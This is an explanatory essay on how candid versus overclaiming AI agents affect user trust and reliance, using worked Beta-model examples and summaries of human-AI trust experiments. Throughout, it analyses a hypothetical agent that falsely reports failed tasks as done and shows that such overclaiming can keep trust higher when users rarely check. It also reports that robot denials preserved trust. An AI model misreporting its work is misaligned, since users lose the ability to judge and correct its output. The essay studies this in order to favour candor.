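
Suppose successes and failures each have a weight of 1, and a user starts at Beta(8, 2), as if they had already seen eight successes and two failures. Their trust is 0.80. One success raises it to 9/11, or 0.82, and one failure lowers it to 8/11, or 0.73. The failure moves trust four times as far even though it has the same weight, because the user expected a success.

Later outcomes change trust less because the tally is larger. After 20 more tasks, 16 of them successful, the tally is 24 successes and 6 failures. Trust is still 0.80, but another failure lowers it only to 0.77. An agent that admits a failure on its first task therefore loses nearly three times as much trust as one that admits a failure on its 21st.

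If failures weigh more than successes, trust settles below the agent's actual success rate. For an agent that succeeds at a share *r* of its tasks, trust approaches

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Guo and Yang illustrate their model with a weight of 20 for successes and 50 for failures. With those weights, trust in an agent that completes 80% of its tasks would settle at about 0.62.

One study tested a model of trust on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' automatic threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, the model fit their ratings best when it gave failures more weight than successes.

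The model used each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that to predict the others. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. It was less accurate for people whose trust swung widely, and four participants reported very low trust almost throughout. Candid reports might do little to raise trust in people like those four.

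The model assumes that people find out right away whether the machine succeeded. That was true of the drone experiment, but an agent's user often has only the agent's report.

### Two agents over 20 tasks

The earlier worked example followed a user's opinion through a single failure, but the same reasoning can cover a longer period. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two agents each complete 16 of 20 tasks. One admits its four failures. The other claims success on all 20, and the user discovers that one of those claims is false.

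The user keeps one tally for the work, starting at Beta(8, 2), and another for honest reporting, starting at Beta(9, 1). Every outcome has a weight of 1, except that the discovered overclaim has a weight of *w* in the honesty tally.

| | Candid agent | Overclaiming agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived success rate | (8 + 16) / 30 = 0.80 | (8 + 19) / 30 = 0.90 |
| Perceived honesty | (9 + 20) / 30 = 0.967 | (9 + 19) / (29 + *w*) = 28 / (29 + *w*) |
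| Trust, as the product of the two | 0.773 | 25.2 / (29 + *w*) |

If the overclaim weighs no more than an honest report, the overclaiming agent leads, at 0.84, but the candid agent leads once *w* exceeds about 3.6.

The user gives failures extra weight, which makes it harder for the candid agent to lead because the user sees all four of its failures and only one of the other agent's. If failures weigh 2.5 times as much as successes, as in Guo and Yang's illustration, the candid agent's perceived success rate drops to 0.67 and the other agent's to 0.86. The candid agent then leads only if *w* exceeds about 8.2.

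The user might also discover more than one of the four overclaims, or none. If they have a 25% chance of discovering each one, they have a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of discovering at least one. In the table, successes and failures have equal weights again.

| Overclaims discovered | Probability | When the candid agent leads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | Never |
| One | 42% | *w* above 3.6 |
| Two | 21% | *w* above 1.1 |
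| Three | 5% | *w* above 0.3 |
| Four | Under 1% | Any positive *w* |

This assumes that discoveries are independent. But a user who finds one false claim may look for more, which would make several discoveries more likely and help the candid agent.

The overclaiming agent also benefits because the user counts unchecked claims as successes. Suppose the user instead checks five of the 20 tasks at random and counts only those. With either agent, they will find an average of four complete and one incomplete, so both agents have a perceived success rate of 12/15, or 0.80. Perceived honesty is 14/15 for the candid agent and 13 / (14 + *w*) for the other, so the candid agent leads however little weight *w* the user gives the overclaim. If the user takes unchecked claims at face value, the candid agent leads only when the user reacts strongly to a false report.

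### Algorithm aversion

A candid agent shows users all its failures, and people who see a machine fail may switch to a worse alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less likely than others to choose it over a less accurate human forecaster.

In the first of five studies, 361 people predicted how well business students had done in their degree. Before the main task, some participants saw how accurate the model's forecasts were for 15 students, some saw how accurate their own were, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students.

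Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen neither the model's results nor their own, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 among people who had seen neither and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant.

The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth paid $1, so the model was close enough only about 18% of the time. Participants had read that the model was sophisticated, so some of the lost confidence may have been a reasonable correction, even though choosing their own forecasts cost them money.

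The effect also appeared when the model was far more accurate than people. In two studies on airline passenger numbers, people's forecasts had nearly twice the model's average error, but seeing the model's results still made participants less likely to choose it. The aversion persisted in another study where participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own judgment can't fully explain it.

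Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen it perform.

The model made no false claims about its accuracy, so these studies measure how much trust people lose when they see it make errors. Users of an agent that hides its failures are in a similar position to people who have not yet seen the model's results.

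Later research suggests that people don't dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and they describe the earlier findings as evidence of what happens after people see an algorithm err.

Seeing results can also build trust. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that as people learned the outcomes of a series of predictions, their trust generally rose when the system was accurate. When the system did worse than the person would have done alone, trust dropped on the next prediction, and the person's own performance suffered. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that one visible failure needn't outweigh a good record.

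Giving users some control may also help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. An agent that names two failed files lets the user correct its work, which might make the failures easier to accept. However, changing a forecast is different from finishing a task the agent left incomplete.

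### Confidently wrong answers

A visible error may damage trust more if the system was confident about it. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues tested this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Each player saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and stated confidence. The questions were fictional, so players couldn't look up the answers. Players judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment and immediately learned the result.

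In the control group, the system answered correctly about 70% of the time and was generally more confident when it was right. Other groups saw ten such answers, then a run of wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, and then more answers like the first ten.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet after question 40 | Average earnings per question after the errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8¢ | 5.3¢ |
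| One | 6.4¢ | 4.8¢ |
| Three | 5.9¢ | 5.0¢ |
| Five | 5.3¢ | 4.0¢ |
| Seven | 5.5¢ | 3.7¢ |
| Nine | 5.8¢ | 2.9¢ |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on players' bets. After five such errors, players were still betting about 1.5 cents less than the control group at least 25 questions later. In the Beta model, early failures gradually lose influence because they become a smaller share of the tally. The bets showed little sign of that, although the game lasted less than seven minutes on average and each group had only 27 to 39 players.

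The bets are an imperfect measure of trust, because players could also win by betting that an answer was wrong. A low bet may mean that they no longer knew how to interpret the confidence figure. After the system made five confident errors, players eventually judged its answers almost as accurately as the control group did, but they kept betting less.

The control group provides some evidence for candor. Its system also got about 18 of the 60 questions wrong, but gave those answers with only 20% to 55% confidence, and players' bets rose during the game. People can apparently come to rely more on a system that is often wrong if it signals when it might be wrong.

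However, the groups that saw confident errors also saw more errors overall. A fairer test would add a group that saw the same sequence of wrong answers, each given with low confidence.

Another group's results come closer to separating the effect of confidence from that of accuracy. After the first ten questions, this group's system gave five correct answers with only 10% to 40% confidence. It made fewer errors than the control group's system, but players still bet less than the control group did. The effect was smaller than after confident errors, but these players went on to earn 4.2 cents per question, hardly more than the 4.0 cents earned after five confident errors. An agent that often says it may have failed when it hasn't could therefore also make its reports less useful.

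Confident errors on one type of question also lowered trust in answers to another. When the system was confidently wrong about only math or only trivia, players' bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. A user who discovers that an agent's report about a spreadsheet was false may likewise trust its reports about code less.

### Repair and the decision to delegate

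In the betting game, players saw every result whether or not they trusted the system, but a user who stops delegating to an agent gets no new evidence about it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that includes both the user's choice of whether to delegate and the robot's response to its failures.

The data in one study came from 16 people who each played 60 rounds as a hospital worker. In each round, the participant either let a robot deliver medicine alone or steered it by hand. The robot succeeded on 75% of the deliveries it made alone. When it failed, an administrator told the participant, and the robot gave an explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

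The researchers used a hidden Markov model, in which trust is an unseen state that switches between high and low. They estimated the chance of each switch from people's choices.

| What happened | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded | 100% | 21% |
| It failed and gave a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| It failed and gave a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
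| It failed, apologized and promised to improve | 67% | 4% |
| It failed and denied responsibility | 88% | 0% |
| The participant steered it by hand | 14% | 0% |

Of the four messages, denials best preserved high trust, and long explanations best restored low trust. The denials blamed incorrect room information or an absent recipient, which participants couldn't check. This fits the earlier finding that a denial helps while people can still believe it. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials when the robot is at fault.

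These estimates rest on few failures. Even if participants had never steered by hand, the robot would have failed only about 240 times in total, or about 60 times per message if the messages were equally common. A difference between 4% and 10% could reflect only a few decisions.

In the model, a success was about twice as likely as a long explanation to restore trust. But people with low trust sent the robot alone on only about half of the simple deliveries. Always sending it alone would have given them a 16% chance (0.75 × 0.21) per delivery of regaining high trust through a success. Sending it half the time cut that to about 8%. Lee and See describe this closed loop of trust and use.

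More trust wasn't necessarily better for participants, though. They gained 50 points when the robot succeeded alone, lost 100 when it failed, and gained 30 when they steered it themselves. At a 75% success rate, sending the robot alone earned an average of 12.5 points, less than half what steering earned. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match steering. A message that repaired trust enough for people to send the robot alone again therefore lowered their delivery score.

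### Learning with and without feedback

Participants in all of these experiments learned how the machine had performed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied whether people received this information. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most conditions, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer.

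On the first four questions, the AI adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants who had talked with the adviser then adopted its answer.

| Experiment | Told the correct answers? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
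| Second | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| Fourth | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied more on an adviser that had always been right than on one that had always been wrong. When they didn't, the adviser's record made no significant difference. The first two experiments took place at different times, but the same pattern appeared in the third, which randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not.

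The third experiment was also a harder test because, on the fifth question, the adviser always tried to talk participants out of the correct answer they had been most confident in. When participants received no feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still succeeded 48% of the time.

Some participants in that experiment saw only a one-line recommendation instead of having a conversation. They followed it less often, but feedback made a similar difference. With feedback, 25% adopted the answer if earlier recommendations had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People seem to have learned from the results how reliable the adviser was, with or without a conversation.

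The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones and gave everyone feedback. A perfect record helped the AI advisers but made no significant difference for the human ones (51% against 45%). On the first question, before any adviser had a record, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and lose it only when they see evidence of errors. Most of the hospital participants started with low trust, but they had already seen the robot fail in practice rounds.

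Suspicion alone didn't change how much people later relied on the adviser. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, participants who initially disagreed with the adviser on the first four questions switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. They resisted many of the false claims but were no more cautious on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Similarly, a user who doubts an AI system's claim to have finished a task but doesn't open the files might still trust its next claim.

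Participants also didn't always act on their opinions of an adviser. In the first experiment, they rated the adviser that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still adopted its final answer. In the second, people without feedback thought the adviser that was always right had made fewer errors than the one that was always wrong, but they followed both equally.

The experiments didn't include an adviser designed to admit uncertainty, so they don't show whether people reward candor. Participants also earned nothing for being right and had only five short conversations, so people with more at stake might learn faster. But the results show that people may not learn to distrust a bad source just by using it repeatedly.

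When an AI system admits a failure, the user learns about it without checking the work. To find out whether the tasks marked "done" are complete, the user needs evidence from outside the system's report, such as a test, an opened file or a customer complaint.

Without that evidence, more experience can increase misplaced trust. In the 20-task example, a user who never discovers an overclaim has a trust score of 0.90 for the overclaiming agent and 0.77 for the candid one. After 200 tasks at the same rates, the scores are 0.99 and 0.80.

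## Whether candid reports lead to better decisions about when to rely

An agent that admits its failures may get a lower trust score than one that hides them, but its user might still make better decisions. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting good work and checking or rejecting bad work.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to measure both parts of appropriate reliance. A person answers a question alone, sees an AI system's advice and then gives a final answer. The measure counts only cases where the first answer and the advice differ, because someone who already agreed with the system may not have relied on it.

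- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept their own answer.

A perfect decision-maker would score 1 on both. But more trust tends to raise the first score and lower the second, so it can lead to worse decisions overall.

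As an invented example, suppose two people each disagree with an AI system on 100 yes-or-no questions. The wary person scores 0.4 on AI reliance and 0.8 on self-reliance, and the trusting person scores 0.7 and 0.4. The table shows how many of the 100 questions each person gets right.

| | System right in 50 of the 100 | System right in 80 of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wary person | 20 + 40 = 60 | 32 + 16 = 48 |
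| Trusting person | 35 + 20 = 55 | 56 + 8 = 64 |

The trusting person does worse with the weaker system and better with the stronger one, but would score higher on a trust questionnaire in both cases.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the system's advice was wrong on half of them. For about half of the participants, the system also highlighted the words that most influenced its judgment.

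The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance stayed at about 70%. Participants trusted the system about equally with and without the highlights (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the improvement. Participants who trusted the system more were more likely to accept both its good and its bad advice. Since they rated their trust only at the end, trust may have influenced their decisions, but their decisions may also have influenced their ratings.

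Even with the highlights, participants didn't do significantly better with the system than alone. Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate only if the person and the system together outperform either one alone. By that high standard, neither group relied on the system appropriately.

These measures need some adapting for agents, because a user who asks an agent to update ten files doesn't usually try to update them first. The nearest equivalents are the share of finished files the user accepts without checking and the share of unfinished files the user catches.

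Schemmer and colleagues also point out that if people can't distinguish a system's errors from its correct answers, their best policy is to always rely on a system that does better than they would and never rely on one that does worse. An agent that always reports "all done" leaves its user in much the same position, except that the user can also take the time to check its work.

### When checking is worth the time

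Another invented example shows how admissions can change the decision to check. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and fails at 20. Checking a task takes five minutes, and a failure that the user misses costs 60 minutes later. If a share *q* of the agent's "done" reports are false, checking one of them pays when

60*q* > 5, or *q* > 8.3%

If an agent reports all 100 tasks as done but failed 20 of them, the user should check everything, which takes 500 minutes. If the agent admits 15 of those failures, only five of the remaining 85 reports are false, or 5.9%. The user should then accept all 85 and lose 300 minutes to the five missed failures.

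| Failures admitted | False "done" reports | Cheaper choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 100 (20%) | Check them all | 500 minutes |
| 10 | 10 of 90 (11.1%) | Check them all | 450 minutes |
| 15 | 5 of 85 (5.9%) | Accept them all | 300 minutes |
| 20 | 0 of 80 | Accept them all | 0 minutes |

The agent must admit at least 13 failures before the user can stop checking. If it admits fewer, each admission still saves the user one check.

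The calculation assumes that a check always finds the failure, that every admission is true and that any "done" report is as likely to be false as any other. It leaves out repair time because all 20 failed tasks need repair whichever agent the user has. The 60 minutes covers only the extra harm of discovering a failure late.

The user must also know roughly how often "done" is false, which takes feedback on how tasks turned out. A user who wrongly trusts the agent that always says "done" will check nothing and lose 1,200 minutes to the 20 missed failures, 700 more than checking everything would take.

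Higher stakes reduce the benefit of partial candor. If a missed failure wastes 600 minutes, checking saves time on average whenever more than 0.83% of "done" reports are false. The user of the agent that admits 15 failures should then check the other 85 tasks. That takes 425 minutes, only 75 fewer than checking all 100 tasks from the agent that admits none.

Hedging can also use up the time saved. Suppose the agent marks the same 15 failures as "may have failed", but also marks some finished tasks, and the user checks everything it marks. With ten false alarms, the user spends 125 minutes on 25 checks and loses 300 minutes to the five unmarked failures, which makes 425 minutes in total. With 25 false alarms, the total is 500 minutes, the same as for the agent that always says "done".

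### Uncertain answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make better decisions when a system expresses uncertainty. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

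| Group | Final answer matched the system's | Final answer correct | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not asked |
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

Compared with people who saw no hedges, those who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less, answered more questions correctly and were less willing to use it. All three differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these measures.

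People with no AI system did best, and took less time than people who saw the system's answers without hedges. This is partly because the system was wrong half the time. On the questions it got wrong, 64.7% of people without it answered correctly, compared with 33.0% of those who saw its answers without hedges.

Participants seem to have used the hedges as a reason to check. In the first-person group, they reported basing their decision partly on the system's answer 57.4% of the time when it was hedged and 73.2% when it wasn't. They reported doing their own internet search 34.1% of the time when the answer was hedged and 23.0% when it wasn't.

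Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. To see how this hurt participants, the researchers compared hedged and unhedged answers separately for questions the system got right and those it got wrong.

| Hedge | System's answer | Participants correct without the hedge | Participants correct with the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
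| First-person | Right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person | Wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | Right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal | Wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Hedges helped people avoid some wrong answers but also led them to reject some right ones. If these averages held for other systems, randomly placed impersonal hedges would improve decisions only if the system was right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the limit would be about 74%. With a system that is right 90% of the time, impersonal hedges would lower people's accuracy on the hedged questions by about nine percentage points.

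Hedges placed only on wrong answers would avoid that loss. The limits are rough, though, because this part of the analysis was exploratory, and people might learn to ignore hedges from a system that was usually right.

First-person hedges may also have made people more careful with answers that had no hedge. When the system was wrong and didn't hedge, participants in the first-person group answered 43.6% of questions correctly, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. More participants in the first-person group attributed the hedges to the system's limitations (20.7%, against 7.4% in the impersonal group), which might explain why their caution extended to answers without hedges.

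The exact wording can have a much larger effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". If an agent used the first phrase for work with a 60% chance of being right, people would discard or redo much that was good. A percentage might be more informative, but this comparison covered only verbal phrases.

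### Matching the wording to the system's confidence

To hedge the right answers, a system needs a way to tell which ones are likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used the probability that a language model assigns to its own answer. This probability, which they call model confidence, often tracks how likely the answer is to be right, but users don't normally see it.

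The researchers compared model confidence with human confidence, which is a person's estimate of the chance that the answer is right after reading the model's explanation. They looked at two differences:

- The calibration gap is the difference between how well human confidence and model confidence match the model's actual accuracy.
- The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

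A general warning might narrow the calibration gap by making people less confident in every answer, but it wouldn't narrow the discrimination gap, which matters more to a user deciding which files to open.

In experiments with 301 people and three language models, participants who read the models' usual explanations tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In a release from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers calls this a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

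The researchers then had the models rewrite their explanations to express low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. The hedges in the medical experiment couldn't have this effect because they were placed at random.

However, Steyvers and colleagues measured what people believed about the answers, not whether they then checked the ones that needed checking. They also chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Reporting confidence would work for an agent only if its confidence dropped when its work had failed. An agent that wrongly logged two files as updated might honestly report high confidence in both.

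### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A report can also help the user judge the work by giving reasons or pointing to evidence. In a later experiment, described in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether each answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included links to sources.

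| Feature of the response | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but less than with an explanation | Fell |

In the experiment, explanations made every answer more persuasive, while sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When an agent reports on its work, an explanation might be a paragraph about how it updated the files, and a source might be a link to each file or to the test results. If the finding also applies to agents, the links should improve the user's decisions more than the paragraph does.

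People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. The contradictions were, in effect, unintentional admissions of error, because they exposed a problem with that particular answer. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the result may depend on those three questions.

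In the hotel-review experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept good advice but did not significantly change how often they accepted bad advice. The kind of explanation might account for the difference. Readers can judge a word highlighted in the review for themselves, but a fluent paragraph may add claims that take more work to check.

### Warnings that depend on the user's trust

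A system could also adjust its warnings to how much the user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this in *Adjust for Trust* (2026) with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from descriptions of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 cases. After each case, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in a simulated AI assistant from 0 to 10.

Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. But they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

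Srinivasan and Thomason then had the assistant give reasons for its recommendation when the user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. These changes reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high also made them less likely to accept wrong advice, but pauses didn't stop people with low trust from rejecting good advice.

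A pause doesn't indicate whether the advice is right, but it seems to help by making overly trusting people think again, as the random hedges may have done in the medical experiment. Caution that isn't tied to any particular answer can therefore improve decisions when people are too trusting, but it slows them down on good answers as well as bad ones.

Adjusting a report to the user's level of trust also differs from candor. A user with low trust and one with high trust could receive the same diagnosis, equally likely to be right, but with opposite arguments about it. In the ten-file case, both users need the names of the two failed files.

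Measuring trust is also a practical obstacle. The assistant in these experiments relied on trust ratings that people gave after every case. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behavior alone, the estimates weren't accurate enough to show when it was very high or low.

### Explanations that make a system seem honest

Some kinds of candor raise trust more than they improve decisions. In an experiment by Mehrotra and colleagues, 160 people estimated the calories in pictures of food and chose whether to rely on an AI agent or on their own judgment. The agent's explanations stressed honesty about its abilities and confidence, transparency about how it reached its decisions, or fairness, by disclosing possible biases in its data or algorithms.

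Explanations that stressed honesty were better at building and restoring trust. But people had an appropriate level of trust more often when the agent disclosed possible biases.

The bias explanations may have worked better because a warning about bias gives people something to look for. If an agent discloses that its data contains few pictures of soup, for instance, a user can be more careful when the picture shows soup. A statement about its general honesty gives no such clue. The experiment doesn't establish that this is the reason.

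Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, showed that explaining errors can mislead people. In three studies, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one. Telling them why it might make mistakes raised their trust and made them rely on it more, even when this wasn't warranted.

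Knowing why an aid makes mistakes can help people excuse the ones they have seen without helping them spot the next one. An agent's explanation that it "sometimes has trouble with complex files" could have the same effect. This may reassure the user, but it doesn't help them decide which files to check unless they know which ones are complex for the agent.

A report that names the two locked files avoids this problem. An admission improves decisions about when to rely on an agent if it helps the user tell good outputs from bad ones.

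## What single-session and long-term studies can show

An AI's report that names two failed files may help a user decide what to check that day, but the case for candor also depends on what the user does over the following weeks. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most studies of AI-assisted decisions test an intervention in a single session. They measure accuracy, reliance and trust right afterward, so they can't show whether the effects last.

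Research on trust in machines uses four main designs, and each can answer only some questions about candor.

| Design | What it can show about candor | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot scenario | How people judge an admission or a false claim when everything else is the same | People have to imagine the stakes |
| Repeated trials in one sitting | How trust moves after each error or admission | Participants have to continue, and often learn results sooner than real users would |
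| Study over days or weeks | Whether a first reaction lasts, and whether people keep delegating | Novelty affects the early ratings, and unhappy people drop out |
| Usage logs | How people respond to real reports on their own work | Nobody assigned the reports at random, and failures that users never noticed leave no complaint |

Asking people to imagine a failure can exaggerate their reaction. In the survey of heavy agent users, people who had only imagined a failure were less willing to delegate afterward than people who had experienced one.

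Leaving is one of the main ways users respond when they lose trust, and studies that make participants continue can't measure it. Players in the betting game, for example, couldn't leave.

Logs have the opposite problem, because users are free to leave but researchers may not know why they left.

### Early and late errors in one sitting

Several experiments on repeated legal advice show that researchers can measure changes in trust within a single session. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model that was either fairly accurate or not. People with the accurate model said they trusted it more as the cases went on, and they did not follow its advice any less.

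Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, varied whether an algorithm made errors early or late. Their 208 participants judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing the algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors but soon recovered. Reliance fell only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people who have seen a system do well become more tolerant of an occasional mistake.

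This could help an agent that overclaims, because its failures stay hidden until someone checks, and by then the user may have come to trust it. A candid agent's first failure is visible on the first job. Discovering an overclaiming agent's failure late might therefore reduce trust less than a candid agent's early admission does. But the errors in this experiment were bad advice, and people may be less tolerant of a false claim about finished work.

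Timing may also matter less outside the laboratory. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) found that timing had no significant effect on reliance when users had more control over how to use an algorithm's predictions. Users have that kind of control when they can choose to give an agent three files instead of ten.

### First impressions over three sessions

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, had participants complete three sessions at two-day intervals. In every session, participants searched a website twice for the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements, and earned £0.25 each time they found it. They could search by hand or ask an intelligent system for a suggestion. The system was either right or wrong for a whole session, and eight groups covered every possible order of right and wrong sessions.

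People could open a suggested house to see whether it met the requirements. Those who asked for a suggestion submitted it 62% of the time in accurate sessions and 15% in inaccurate ones. In the group whose system was always wrong, the share of people asking for help fell from 54% on the first search to 29% on the last.

Averaged over the three sessions, people who got accurate advice only in the first session trusted the system significantly more than people who got it only in the last. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter. But the average is higher when the accurate session comes first, even if a session's timing doesn't change its effect on trust. Suppose trust starts at 4, rises by 1 after an accurate session and falls by 0.5 after an inaccurate one. An accurate session followed by two inaccurate ones gives ratings of 5, 4.5 and 4, which average 4.5. Two inaccurate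 sessions followed by an accurate one give 3.5, 3 and 4, which also end at 4 but average 3.5.

Trust could also recover from a bad start. In the group that got inaccurate advice first and accurate advice afterward, trust rose after the second session and again after the third, perhaps because the system seemed to be improving.

Of the 255 people who began, 203 completed all three sessions, encouraged by a £1 bonus for returning. The eight final groups had 24 to 26 people each, so bad advice probably didn't drive many more people away than good advice did. But 26 people never asked the system for help, and the researchers left them out of the trust analysis because they had nothing to rate. A study of how admitting failure affects trust would need to include such people, since an early admission may put them off asking for help.

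### Users who drop out

Suppose 100 people use an overclaiming agent. After they discover some failures it had reported as successes, half rate it 4 out of 5 and half rate it 2, for an average of 3. If 40 of the users who rated it 2 quit, the average among the remaining 60 rises to 3.67, although nobody has changed their rating. A candid agent that kept all 100 of its users at an average of 3.3 would look worse.

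*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a field trial that had this problem. The participants were gig drivers, whose income depended on when they chose to work. A tool recommended working hours and estimated what each driver would earn. The trial called for seven days of use within two weeks. Drivers could ignore the tool's schedule or pause, and 33 of the 51 who began completed all seven days.

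Each driver saw one of four versions. The hedged version gave a range for what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, instead of what "you" would earn.

| How the tool presented its estimates | Trust on the first day | Daily trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One figure for the week | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| One figure for each day | 3.06 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| A range | 3.87 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
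| A range with hedged wording | 3.22 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

Trust is measured on a five-point scale. Reliance means that a driver planned to use the tool at least as much the next day and then completed that day's survey. The estimates in the last two columns adjust for how drivers' earnings compared with the tool's figures.

Drivers who saw the hedged version trusted it least, but they relied on it significantly more than drivers who saw one weekly figure, and fewer of them dropped out. Chen and colleagues note that drivers unhappy with the other versions may have left instead of reporting low trust. Dropout can't fully explain the difference in trust, because trust in the hedged version was already lower than in the weekly figure on the first day, when dropout was similar across the groups.

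The hedging may not have kept people using the tool. The fairest comparison is between the two versions with ranges, which differed only in wording. In that comparison, hedging lowered trust by 0.75 points and did not significantly change reliance. The trial does show that people can keep using a tool they trust less, though half of the $40 fee depended on finishing, which may have kept some drivers in the study.

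### From ten days to several years

Shah, Porter and colleagues surveyed 71 computer science students before and after an 80-minute class on the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and again after a 10-day project (*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, 2025).

| | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the class | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
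| After the project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

Of the students whose trust had risen after the class, 40% said it fell during the project. Many said Copilot needed a competent programmer to finish what it couldn't do. A study that ended with the class would have missed this drop in trust.

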